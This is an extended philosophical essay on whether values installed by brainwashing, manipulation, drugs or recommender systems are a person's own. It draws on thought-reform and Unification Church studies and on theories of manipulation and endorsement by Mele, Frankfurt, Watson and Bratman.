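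### Prisoners who went home

The word "brainwashing" entered English in the early 1950s, when the journalist Edward Hunter translated a Chinese colloquialism for the Communist programme of "thought reform". Many people in the West took it to mean an irresistible technique for replacing someone's beliefs and values. The Chinese authorities used thought reform on several hundred Western civilians in prison, and a milder version on prisoners of war in Korea. Releasing these people removed the suspected cause of any change in their values.

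In *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein divides the prison method into two phases. In the first, "unfreezing", guards and cellmates wore the prisoner down with hunger, lack of sleep, chains and insults, and cut him off from everyone he knew. They refused to see him as anything but a guilty criminal, and kept up the pressure day and night for weeks or months. In the second, "changing", he grew close to cellmates who sincerely believed in reform, and began to judge his past by their standards. He might decide that his innocent letters about a trip through farmland had passed economic intelligence to America. Once he confessed sincerely, the others befriended him and his isolation ended.

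The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, studied 25 Westerners who had been through such prisons. Three or four years after their release, he considered only one of them, a Jesuit, to be a truly successful convert. Most of the others were harsher about Communism than before their arrest. Schein also found lasting conversion rare among civilians and virtually absent among prisoners of war.

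Many prisoners of war had nevertheless signed peace petitions or made propaganda broadcasts. Estimates of how many collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. They collaborated mostly to survive. More than 40% of the prisoners in the camps died in the first six months, and the Chinese gave extra food to those who cooperated. If a man who collaborated only to survive stops praising Communism on the boat home, he hasn't lost a value, because he never held it. The civilians are more informative because some of them had sincerely changed their minds before they left.

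Several of those civilians soon wondered how they could ever have believed what they had professed. Others wavered for years between the two sides. A few still thought they were guilty and kept living by ethical principles they had adopted from their captors, even when this met with hostility in the United States. Schein thought that a change lasted if it fitted the person's other values and if people at home supported it. If he is right, whether people keep a value depends as much on where they go next as on how they acquired it.

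Lifton adds that the prisoners who rejected Communism were still struggling with fear, guilt and a picture of themselves as "imperialists". Some also said the ordeal had made them more sensitive to other people. Their declared opinions had largely recovered, but an interviewer who asked only about Communism would have missed these other effects.

He also interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals and called them essentially failures of thought reform, because they had all chosen to leave for Hong Kong. The people it had worked best on presumably stayed in China, where they were still exposed to the influence. The Westerners are a better sample in this respect, since the authorities expelled them whether or not they had changed.

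### How many people joined the Unification Church and how many left

In the 1970s the argument moved to new religious movements, above all the Unification Church of the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon. Parents who believed that the church had brainwashed their adult children sometimes paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls testing that belief by following more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's (1984) review of her book on the study, 10% of attendees joined for longer than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

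An American study had similar results. According to *Psychological induction into the large-group*, 71% of participants dropped out after the first two days of a 21-day sequence, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, which may have given them less reason to leave.

Barker's figures refute the claim that the church's methods were irresistible and irreversible, but not the more modest claim that the workshops installed new values in a few people. About 4% of the Parkinson's patients in the European survey gambled pathologically, and nobody takes the other 96% as proof that dopamine drugs can't cause gambling. Very few of the 40 long-term members would have come to see Moon as the Messiah if they had never met his followers. It's harder to determine whether the workshops gave them reasons or wore them down, and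 we can't do so by counting members.

The people who left did not go through a withdrawal test either, since in such a test the influence stops first and then the value may fade. Most of them presumably lost their faith or their patience while the influence was still at work, and then left. So the church often could not sustain a commitment even with daily contact.

Deprogramming came closer to removing the suspected cause, because it took members away from the church while they still believed. Barker reports that they frequently went back more fanatical than before. But the deprogrammers did much more than remove that influence. They locked people up to "cure" them of their faith, and a woman whose parents have had her kidnapped has a new reason to trust the church over her family.

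Looking only at current members would give a very different impression of the church's power. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes a questionnaire she gave to 425 of them in 1979. Asked when they had first accepted Moon as the Messiah, only three said they were still not certain. She concedes that the question was loaded, but we would expect near-unanimity even with a neutral one, because people with doubts kept leaving.

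### What the two sides mean by brainwashing

Part of the dispute is over what "brainwashing" means. Kent and Lindquist (2020) point out in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that some scholars use the word for a programme that leaders run, and others for the state of mind the programme is supposed to produce. A programme can exist and mostly fail. The Chinese prisons certainly ran one, and Lifton's single convert is evidence about how well it worked, not whether it existed.

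The sides also disagree about when brainwashing is supposed to happen. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent years in a political cult, holds that groups typically don't use it on newcomers. If so, the 90% who went home after a workshop never experienced it, and neither did many who left within months. Children raised in the Unification Church are a better test, and Barker has found that a large majority of the first generation left too. They may have kept some of the church's values, such as its ideal of family life.

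Critics of the idea of brainwashing object that it depends on a loss of free will, which nobody can observe. Benjamin Zablocki, who defends the idea, replies that brainwashed people are unfree only in the sense that society constrains everyone. Barker interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible and irreversible degree. This is a large concession from the scholar whose figures critics of brainwashing cite most often, although it concerns one extreme case. Kent and Lindquist add that scholars on both sides have earned money as expert witnesses, and that several on each side once belonged to such movements.

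### When the result misleads

A value that remains after we remove an influence may still have been installed by it. Elsa could go on loving jazz for decades after leaving the cult that coerced her into it, because by then she would have records, friends who play and memories of good concerts. Some of Schein's civilians kept their captors' ethics in much the same way. The more deeply an influence works a value into the rest of someone's life, the less the value depends on that influence, so this test is worst at detecting the most thorough installations.

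A value that fades once its suspected cause is removed may still have been the person's own. A woman plays in a string quartet for twenty years and would defend chamber music to anyone. Then she moves to a town where nobody plays, and five years later her violin is in the attic and she seldom thinks of it. The quartet kept her love of music going, but she endorsed that love. Most things people care about need some company or practice to last. People who leave a cult lose their friends, their routine and often their home on the same day, so even values they endorsed may fade.

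Both mistakes matter less when values that came from the suspected cause fade much more often than other values after it is removed. Suppose that 8 in 10 urges caused by a drug fade when the patient stops taking it, while only 1 in 10 urges with other causes fade over the same period. If we start with even odds that the drug caused an urge, and the urge then fades, the odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. Now suppose that 6 in 10 of the values a group installed fade after people leave it, and so do 4 in 10 of the values that members worked out for themselves. If we again start with even odds, the probability that the group installed a value rises only to 60% if the value fades and falls only to 40% if it lasts. These rates are made up, but removing the suspected cause is probably a better test for drugs than for groups.

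A better test is to remove only the suspected influence and keep everything else the value needs. Finley could delete the app but keep going to concerts with the same friends. If Finley's love of jazz still fades, the reason can't be a lack of company or practice.

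## Judging whether the process worked through the person's reasoning

Suppose Finley has found that the recommender caused the love of jazz. The videos might have caused it by teaching Finley to hear what a good soloist is doing, or by playing so often that jazz became a compulsion. Most people would trust the love of jazz more if it came from learning to listen. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might justify this reaction, and each works well in some cases and badly in others.

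### Bypassing a person's reasoning

An influence bypasses someone's reasoning if it changes their attitudes without engaging their capacity to assess, accept or reject them. The standard example is Sweet Sally, the kind woman to whom psychologists gave a killer's values overnight. Mele argues that a person in her position neither acts freely nor is morally responsible, because four conditions hold:

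1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to kill anyone.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values, since she had worked to become kind.
3. Manipulators have just changed her values suddenly and radically, so that killing now attracts her. She did not consent to this and is not responsible for it.
4. Nothing remains of her old values that could stop her. Either she can still refrain from killing, but only because of other values that the manipulators implanted, or her new values make refraining unthinkable.

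The last possibility resembles Martin Luther's case. He said he could not do anything but protest, meaning that his convictions, rather than physical force, left him no alternative.

Chuck, the killer whose values the psychologists copied, doesn't meet the third condition because he deliberately made himself cruel. Elsa doesn't meet the first because nothing in her old values ruled out wanting to listen to jazz. A man whom a cult turns against his family over five years doesn't meet the requirement that the change be sudden. Mele says only that someone who meets all four conditions is not responsible. Someone who doesn't meet one may be unfree for another reason, so we can't use the conditions to clear Elsa's cult.

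A small amount of bypassing may not matter. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss Mele's example of Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. He feels a few resistible urges a day and occasionally gives in. If a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him about one urge a day, and he gives in to 5% of these, he eats about nine snacks in six months because of the messages. The messages bypass Carl's reasoning, but he seems as responsible for these snacks as for any others. Unlike Sally, he still had his own commitment to help him resist each urge.

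### People with no history at all

Mele's conditions describe a history that a responsible person must not have. He doesn't also require that her values grew out of her own earlier choices, because imaginary "instant agents", who come into being fully formed, would have no earlier choices.

In one thought experiment, Athena appears by magic with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them at once. If she keeps her values when she could drop them, they seem to be her own, although she has never done anything before. Mele also imagines "minutelings", adult clones that scientists have kept unconscious for years. The scientists give a clone a copy of an ordinary person's psychology, including false memories of that person's life. The clone wakes, lives for at most a minute, and has to make a morally important decision.

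Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for its decision, and he isn't sure that Athena is possible. According to Donald Davidson's theory of how thoughts get their content, she would have no thoughts when she appeared, so she could not act. But if even one such being could be responsible for the first thing it did, responsibility does not require a history.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that responsible people must see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame, and must have come to see themselves that way on the basis of evidence. Mele answers with the example of Phil, a generous man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele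 doubts that most readers would deny him that credit because the belief was implanted.

Few people can trace their values back through a series of good choices, so nearly everything anyone cares about would fail a test that required this. It is more feasible for someone examining a value to look for a specific kind of interference.

### Manipulation by good arguments

A process can engage someone's reasoning throughout and still be manipulative. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that life would be meaningless and not worth living if God did not exist. Jacques believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them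 and kills himself.

James clearly manipulates Jacques, but he doesn't bypass Jacques's reasoning or, on the most natural reading, impair it. So even if someone reasoned their way to a view, we can still condemn the person who led them there. James also changed one of Jacques's beliefs, but not Jacques's view of what makes life worth living.

Bypassing someone's reasoning can also help them act on their own judgment. Patients are more willing to accept a treatment if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Gorin describes a doctor who uses this effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment but that her depression makes difficult. The doctor's wording influences her without giving her a reason, and a test that looked only at that process would miss that she made the decision she would have wanted to make.

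### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting them. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which openly removes options.

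This account works well for online advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stupid" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If a company did advertise diet pills to a girl at such a moment, she would see the advertisement but could not easily find out why it had reached her then.

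The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that, in most such cases, someone is trying to hide their influence and failing. On their view, such a person may be manipulative but hasn't manipulated anyone. This may be true of a clumsy guilt trip, but a teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't hiding what he is doing or why.

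Open influence can also change values without giving reasons. Suppose a father sighs whenever his daughter misses church, and by thirty she feels that missing it is wrong in itself. She always knew the sighs meant he was disappointed, but they gave her no reason to think that going to church was good. His influence passes the hidden-influence test, because the test covers only whether she could notice the influence, not whether it gave her any reasons to assess.

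Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens autonomy, because people who don't know what is moving them can't take it into account. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so empirical research is needed to determine whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A woman might buy one lamp because of a hidden trick and still run the rest of her life according to her own judgment.

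### Trickery and pressure

Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. On Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief or unwarranted guilt. This fits Iago, who deceives Othello into a murderous jealousy, but not the nagging teenager, whose parents may have an accurate view of the phone and of him.

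Trickery is also hard to test for with terminal values. A belief falls short if it is false, but a desire falls short only by some standard of what is worth desiring, so we would have to choose a standard for calling a value corrupt before we could apply the test. We can avoid this by looking for false beliefs or misplaced emotions that led to the value. If Elsa's cult got her to value jazz by telling her that people who dislike it die young, it tricked her, however good jazz is.

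Pressure accounts of manipulation cover the teenager's case. On these accounts, manipulators attach a penalty to refusing that is real but too mild to count as coercion. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. At that point, the doctor has changed only what the patient does. We need further evidence that he has come to value anything new, as we do with the prisoners of war who signed petitions to survive.

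Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no strict definition is possible and that cases just resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we should identify the feature of an influence that made someone call it manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This seems the best approach to values too. We can decide whether the father's sighs were a bad way to teach his daughter without deciding whether they were manipulation.

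### The fox and the grapes

Some people change their preferences without anyone trying to influence them. In the fable, a fox sees grapes he can't reach, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) calls this adaptive preference formation. Elster uses it against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

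We can read the fable in two ways. The fox may come to believe falsely that the grapes are sour, in which case he would want them again if he tasted one. Or his tastes may change along with his beliefs, so that the grapes are now too sour for him however sweet they are.

Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately adjust their wants to their circumstances, which he calls character planning. A dancer who ruins her knee might decide to learn to love choreography. Elster thinks character planning can be good for autonomy and the fox's change is bad for it, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds that Elster never successfully distinguishes the two.

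Elster sometimes says that the fox's change is "purely causal", but the dancer's new love has causes too. He also says that the fox doesn't consciously bring about his change, but people don't consciously bring about their hunger at lunchtime either, and nobody thinks it suspect for that reason. Finally, he says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while preferences about what to prefer shape the dancer's. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants to have only obedient desires, and this wish unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Her preference about her own desires changed how she felt about the dishes, but she may have acquired that preference because her society offered an independent woman so little.

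Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that it explains a person's preference only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could not go on rejecting the grapes as sour if he knew he thought them sour only because they were out of reach. The dancer, however, knows why she took up choreography. She could even hire an expert to change her tastes by covert means, since she would still have made the important decision knowingly.

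Colburn illustrates the test with an example from Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If a woman in the audience learns about the frames, she may still want ice cream, but the explanation for her desire changes. Either she finds other reasons to want it, or she now has a craving she rejects. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Colburn does not require that anyone intend the influence or that it be hard to discover.

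Colburn's test gives a sensible verdict on the woman whose parents raised her to be honest. She can say "my parents drilled it into me" and value honesty as much as ever, so the explanation of why she values it does not depend on her being unaware of that explanation. But the test misses open influences. Prisoners undergoing thought reform in China knew that their captors were starving and insulting them to change their minds. Colburn can accept this, since he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, and leaves open whether it is enough.

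Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Innocent examples are easy to find. A man may take to a new colleague because her laugh resembles his late sister's, without realising it. If he noticed, he might look for other reasons to like her and find plenty. It is hard to see what was wrong with liking her before that.

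Bruckner has also argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes these from the rest. Suppose the dancer had drifted into choreography without planning it, and on reflection is glad she did. By his measure, she has nothing to correct. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the typical examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. The obedient wife's preference might be a problem because it makes her life worse, which would be just as true if she had acquired it in some other way. Bruckner therefore judges a preference by what the person thinks of it now, and Dorsey by its other features, rather than by the process that formed it.

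### Being able to stop or turn back

Ammann judges a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. This test distinguishes Daniel from Elsa without requiring a judgment about whether jazz is worth loving.

It is also puzzling why Daniel kept listening to jazz. He found it boring at first, so he didn't start out of love for it, and if he had only wanted to please his friend, he could have stopped once she was pleased. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people like him as aspiring to a value. They act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something was such a reason, and he treated his boredom as a sign that he had more to learn. Callard thinks that coming to value something in this way can be rational, even though the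 person can't fully appreciate the reasons for it until the end.

Sometimes people have good reason to give up the power to stop a treatment. An alcoholic may enter a clinic on condition that the staff keep the door locked for a month. In the second week he can't leave, however much he wants to, but he chose the treatment knowing he would feel that way. Ammann's test has to include his decision to enter as well as his freedom during the treatment.

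A harder case is a change that someone could have stopped at every step. Suppose a law firm offers an idealistic lawyer £1,000 for each of 100 small compromises, and each one makes her care about justice one percentage point less. By the values she starts with, each loss is worse than the one before. She puts the cost of the kth compromise at £99,000 ÷ (101 − k), which is £990 for the first, about £1,940 for the fiftieth and £99,000 for the last. But when she considers the kth compromise, she has only (101 − k)% of her original concern left, so it seems to cost her

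(101 − k)/100 × £99,000/(101 − k) = £990

Every compromise therefore looks worth £1,000, and she agrees to all of them. The firm pays her £100,000 for a loss she would originally have valued at about £514,000.

She could have refused at any point, so she seems to pass the test. Requiring people to foresee where a change is taking them wouldn't separate the two cases, because Daniel didn't know what it would be like to love jazz either. Callard's account suggests a better distinction. Daniel was trying to come to love jazz, while the lawyer was trying to earn money and never aimed to care less about justice. On this view, both her freedom to stop and what she was trying to do matter.

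### When nobody intended the influence

Susser and colleagues' account covers only intentional influence, so it does not apply to the storm that changed Natalie's values or to the urge to gamble that some Parkinson's patients get from their drugs.

Some philosophers think a manipulator's intention matters. As De Marco and Cyr report, Gideon Yaffe imagines a jailer who confines a boy to a dark room for years to make him too docile to threaten the king. Another boy grows up in similar confinement through misfortune and becomes just as docile. If the jailer's prisoner had begun to rebel, the jailer would have corrected him, but nobody would have corrected the other boy. Yaffe concludes that manipulators leave their victims with fewer possible lives than misfortune does.

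De Marco and Cyr reply that this does not explain why Sally seems unfree. If the psychologists had died as soon as they finished, nobody would have been left to keep her on course, yet she would seem no freer. A defender of Yaffe could say that such skilled psychologists would have ensured the result in advance, but that wouldn't apply to Natalie's case.

Bypassing explains both women's cases, because the storm bypassed Natalie's reasoning just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concludes that cases caused by natural forces give people who hold a bypassing view no reason to switch to a view that focuses on the manipulator. Colburn's and Ammann's tests also work when nobody intended the influence. The fox has no manipulator, and a patient can ask whether he was able to resist his drug's effects.

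Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the person influenced and proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago wronged him with lies. If a bad dream had given Othello the same false belief, the killing would have been a tragedy but not the result of manipulation. If Iago had been an android, Othello would have been just as much a victim. On this account, a recommender system could manipulate Finley without having any intentions, if it did Finley an injustice that explains Finley's behaviour.

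Klenk's test requires us to know what platforms owe their users. It also implies that nothing manipulated Natalie, since a storm can't be unjust. That is a reasonable way to use the word "manipulated", but Natalie's values changed in the same way as Sally's. Bypassing is the more useful test of whether a value came through someone's reasoning.

The law students who came to care about rankings for their own sake are a hard case for every test. The magazine printed the rankings openly, any student could have ignored them, and nobody needs to have tricked or threatened the students. Colburn's test might apply to a student who thinks she cares about rank because it shows which school is best, but actually cares because it is a single number that everyone can compare. The influence was covert if she would stop caring once she saw this. Otherwise, these tests give little reason to object to how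 she came to value rank.

### Values from early childhood

A two-year-old can hardly assess what her parents teach her. If an influence bypasses reasoning whenever the person does not assess it, her parents' lessons bypass her reasoning, and almost everyone's first values count as installed. If it bypasses reasoning only when it goes around a capacity the person already has, the lessons don't count as bypassing, but neither does any indoctrination that starts early enough. Bypassing accounts therefore have trouble with Ernie, whom a goddess designed as a zygote, and with the version of Pereboom's Plum whose community trained him to be selfish.

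Mele's four conditions don't cover young children, because they have no long-standing values for which they are responsible. He discusses two boys who are barely old enough to be responsible for anything. Mickey is kind, while Mike is a little rascal until manipulators replace his values with copies of Mickey's as he sleeps. The next day, both boys are kind to a playmate. Mele is inclined to give Mickey some credit for this but not Mike, because the manipulators gave Mike very different values without his consent and he would have had no chance of being kind otherwise.

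McKenna disagrees. He thinks a child's starting values are a matter of luck, because the child can't control them either way. When children first begin to act responsibly, what matters is the content of their values, and some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's ability to act as a moral agent.

To answer him, Mele reverses the example. Manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind. Most people would find it unfair to blame him. Although Mickey was not yet responsible for his old values, he had presumably learned from what happened when he treated others well or badly, and had adjusted his behaviour. This gave him some control over what he became, and the manipulators overrode it. The reply is convincing for a child of five or six, but less so for a baby, who has not yet had any such control.

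Hidden-influence tests give different answers depending on when we apply them. The honest woman could not have understood at three how her parents were shaping her, but at thirty she can easily work it out. Ammann's test has a similar difficulty, since a toddler can't redirect her upbringing but an adult can often revise its results.

One solution is to judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do later. The honest woman's parents presumably answered her questions, let her meet people who disagreed with them and left her able to change her mind. The jailer set out to prevent his prisoner from ever doing so. By this test, parents may give a child values that she is too young to assess, as long as they don't prevent her from assessing them when she is older. But parents inevitably also teach her many of the standards she will use to assess those values.

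### The three jazz lovers

The table applies each test to Daniel, Elsa and Finley, and adds whether the test requires that someone intended the influence.

| Did the process ... | Daniel | Elsa | Finley | Must someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meet Mele's four conditions? | No | No, since her old values never ruled out enjoying jazz | No | Yes, as he states them |
| bypass the person's reasoning? | No | Yes, at least through the drugs | Unclear, as the videos may have given Finley reasons to like jazz | No |
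| hide an intentional influence? | No | Only if the cult concealed what it was doing | Only if someone at the company meant to influence Finley | Yes |
| rely on trickery? | No | Probably, if it taught her falsehoods about jazz | Only if the videos were misleading | Philosophers disagree |
| rely on pressure? | No | Yes, and on coercion too | Probably not | Philosophers disagree |
| work through an injustice? | No | Yes | Depends on what the platform owed Finley | No |
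| make jazz attractive because other things were out of reach? | No | Possibly, if the cult allowed little else | No | No |
| depend on the person's not knowing about it? | No | Colburn would probably say yes, as he does of people brainwashed into joining a cult | Probably not | No |
| take away the power to stop or turn back? | No | Largely | Somewhat, if watching became compulsive | No |

Mele's conditions are the only ones that clearly fail to catch Elsa's cult, because he designed them for more drastic cases. Finley's results are uncertain mostly because the story leaves out facts that Finley could check. A viewing history would show whether Finley searched for particular musicians and replayed their solos, or let one video run into the next until three in the morning. Finley could also try to recall what the videos said about the music, and consider whether anything in them would persuade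 a friend who had never liked jazz.

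## Asking whether the person endorses the value

Finley might go through the whole viewing history and still not know whether the videos gave any reasons to love jazz. Asking whether Finley stands by that love now is easier. But standing by a desire can mean wanting to be moved by it, thinking its object worthwhile, or planning one's life around it, and people sometimes do one of these without the others. Philosophers disagree about which of them makes a value the person's own.

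### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it. The doctor has a second-order desire, meaning a desire to have a certain desire, but he does not want to take the drug. A man who wants to have the desire to concentrate on his work usually also wants that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and on his account it makes the desire to concentrate the man's own.

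Frankfurt applied the account to addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to restore it. Frankfurt thinks this addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have resisted it. Neither man controls what he does, so, as Sripada notes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), the cases separate theories that base responsibility on control from theories that base it on whether an action expresses the person's self.

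Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who doesn't care which of his desires wins. He neither endorses nor disowns his craving. Many people are probably in this position with some of their values because nobody has ever asked them. If Finley has never thought about whether to be a jazz lover, a quick "yes" may be an opinion Finley formed on hearing the question.

The case of the willing addict suggests that it is more revealing to ask what the person would do if the desire started to fade. The lawyer who wishes she cared less about pleasing her parents would be relieved. A retired engineer who took up painting after his doctor raised his dose of a dopamine drug might do everything he could to keep painting.

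### Thinking it worthwhile

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If a man wants a drink and also wants not to want it, he has two conflicting desires, and we need a reason to say he sides with one of them.

Watson finds the reason in what people judge to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in hurting his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. He adds that people normally begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. They want to act on a particular desire because they have judged the action to be worth doing.

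Watson's account is particularly helpful with upbringing. Suppose a man's family taught him that divorce is always wrong. He now sees no justification for staying in his own marriage, but the thought of leaving still fills him with guilt. He might even say "divorce is wicked" out of habit, and this moral language makes the feeling resemble a value. On this account he doesn't value staying married, because his aversion to leaving comes only from his upbringing and not from his current judgment.

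Watson also warns that a desire can temporarily colour someone's judgment, so that they think its object good only while they have the desire. Drugs and alcohol can do the same. So it makes sense to ask the person again when the desire has passed. But if an influence never stops, the person may never be able to judge without it. Mr. B. became a Johnny Cash fan after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain. He could judge his new taste without the current only by turning his stimulators off, and then the taste was gone too.

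### Keeping to it over time

People can think many things worthwhile without making them part of their lives. A woman may judge that learning Greek, coaching football and caring for an elderly neighbour are equally good ways to spend her evenings, but we can't tell from this judgment which of them she has made her own. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. He sees great value in both and no way to compare them. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each decision fits something he values, but he governs his life less fully over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

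Bratman's solution, as Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency*, is to look at people's plans and policies. A plan is stable, in that someone who has adopted it needs a special reason to reconsider it. A policy is an open-ended plan for a type of situation, and some policies specify how much weight to give a desire when making decisions. A hiring committee might decide to give a lot of weight to a candidate's field and none to their rank. Similarly, a person might decide to treat their love of music as a reason to turn down jobs in towns without an orchestra. On Bratman's account, people identify with a desire if they have a policy of giving it weight in decisions and that policy doesn't conflict with their other policies about what to count as a reason.

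On Bratman's account, such a policy represents the person better than a passing wish does because long-standing policies are a large part of the psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time. An outsider can also partly check whether someone has such a policy. If Finley claims to have made room for jazz but has cancelled every concert since March, we have some reason to doubt the claim.

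However, people can keep to policies they don't believe in. Millgram gives the example of universities whose honour codes require teachers to act as if their students never cheat. A teacher may follow this policy for thirty years, even when she is sure that a student copied his essay. Bratman tries to exclude such cases by requiring that people not hold the policy merely because holding it is expedient. Millgram doubts that this is enough, because people often adopt a policy when their judgments of value don't settle the matter and they need some policy or other.

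The accounts can therefore disagree about Finley. Suppose Finley wants to be moved by the love of jazz, judges when calm that the evenings would be better spent with friends, and has no settled policy either way. Frankfurt would say that Finley endorses the love of jazz, Watson would say that Finley values time with friends more, and Bratman would say that Finley hasn't taken a stand. When all three accounts agree, we can be more confident that we have asked the right question.

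### What endorses the endorsement

If a first-order desire is a person's own only because a second-order desire endorses it, we can ask what makes the second-order desire their own. A third-order desire could endorse it, but that desire would then need a fourth. Strawson's regress about choosing one's own principles goes back in time, whereas this one can arise within a single moment. Watson argues that adding levels only adds more competing desires, since someone might not care which of their second-order desires wins either.

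Frankfurt first replied that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person commits himself decisively to a desire. He argued that such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the last desire has special authority.

Frankfurt's later answer was wholeheartedness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he came to define a decisive commitment as one that a person makes without reservation, seeing no reason to deliberate further. He compared this person to someone who has added a column of figures twice and has no doubt about the total. She can stop, even though she could check it again. She might still be wrong, but anyone who stops deliberating runs that risk.

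The comparison shows that stopping need not be arbitrary, but it is less helpful for telling when people endorse their values, because they can have reservations about nearly everything they care about. The encyclopedia describes critics, including Edwina Barvosa-Carter and Marina Oshana, who think ambivalence is often unavoidable for people who have inherited conflicting traditions or live in a racist society. A woman who values both her grandparents' religion and her own independence may never be wholehearted about either, and it would be odd to conclude that neither value is hers.

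Watson and Bratman can stop the regress without requiring wholeheartedness. For Watson, people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others, so they can't step back from all of them at once. For Bratman, the regress ends with policies that make a person's life coherent. Both answers explain why a person's overall outlook can represent where they stand without a further endorsement, but neither requires the person to have had any part in forming that outlook.

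### Installing the endorsement too

A hypnotist who can give someone a desire could presumably also give them the second-order desire to be moved by it. Sweet Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a killer's values, checked her desire to kill George against those values and approved of it. She would also meet Watson's test if she calmly thought killing George worthwhile, and Bratman's test if the psychologists had given her suitable policies.

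Frankfurt accepts this consequence. Mele quotes him as writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds only that the person's desires and attitudes must be reasonably well integrated. He had already considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and thought that the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick different switches for the same lamp at the same moment are both fully responsible for turning it on.

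Mele replies that two people whose present states of mind are exactly alike can still differ in responsibility because of their histories. But this dispute matters less if we use "endorsed" only for a present attitude. Sally endorses her new values in that sense, but her endorsement can't reassure us about how she got them, since the psychologists installed it too.

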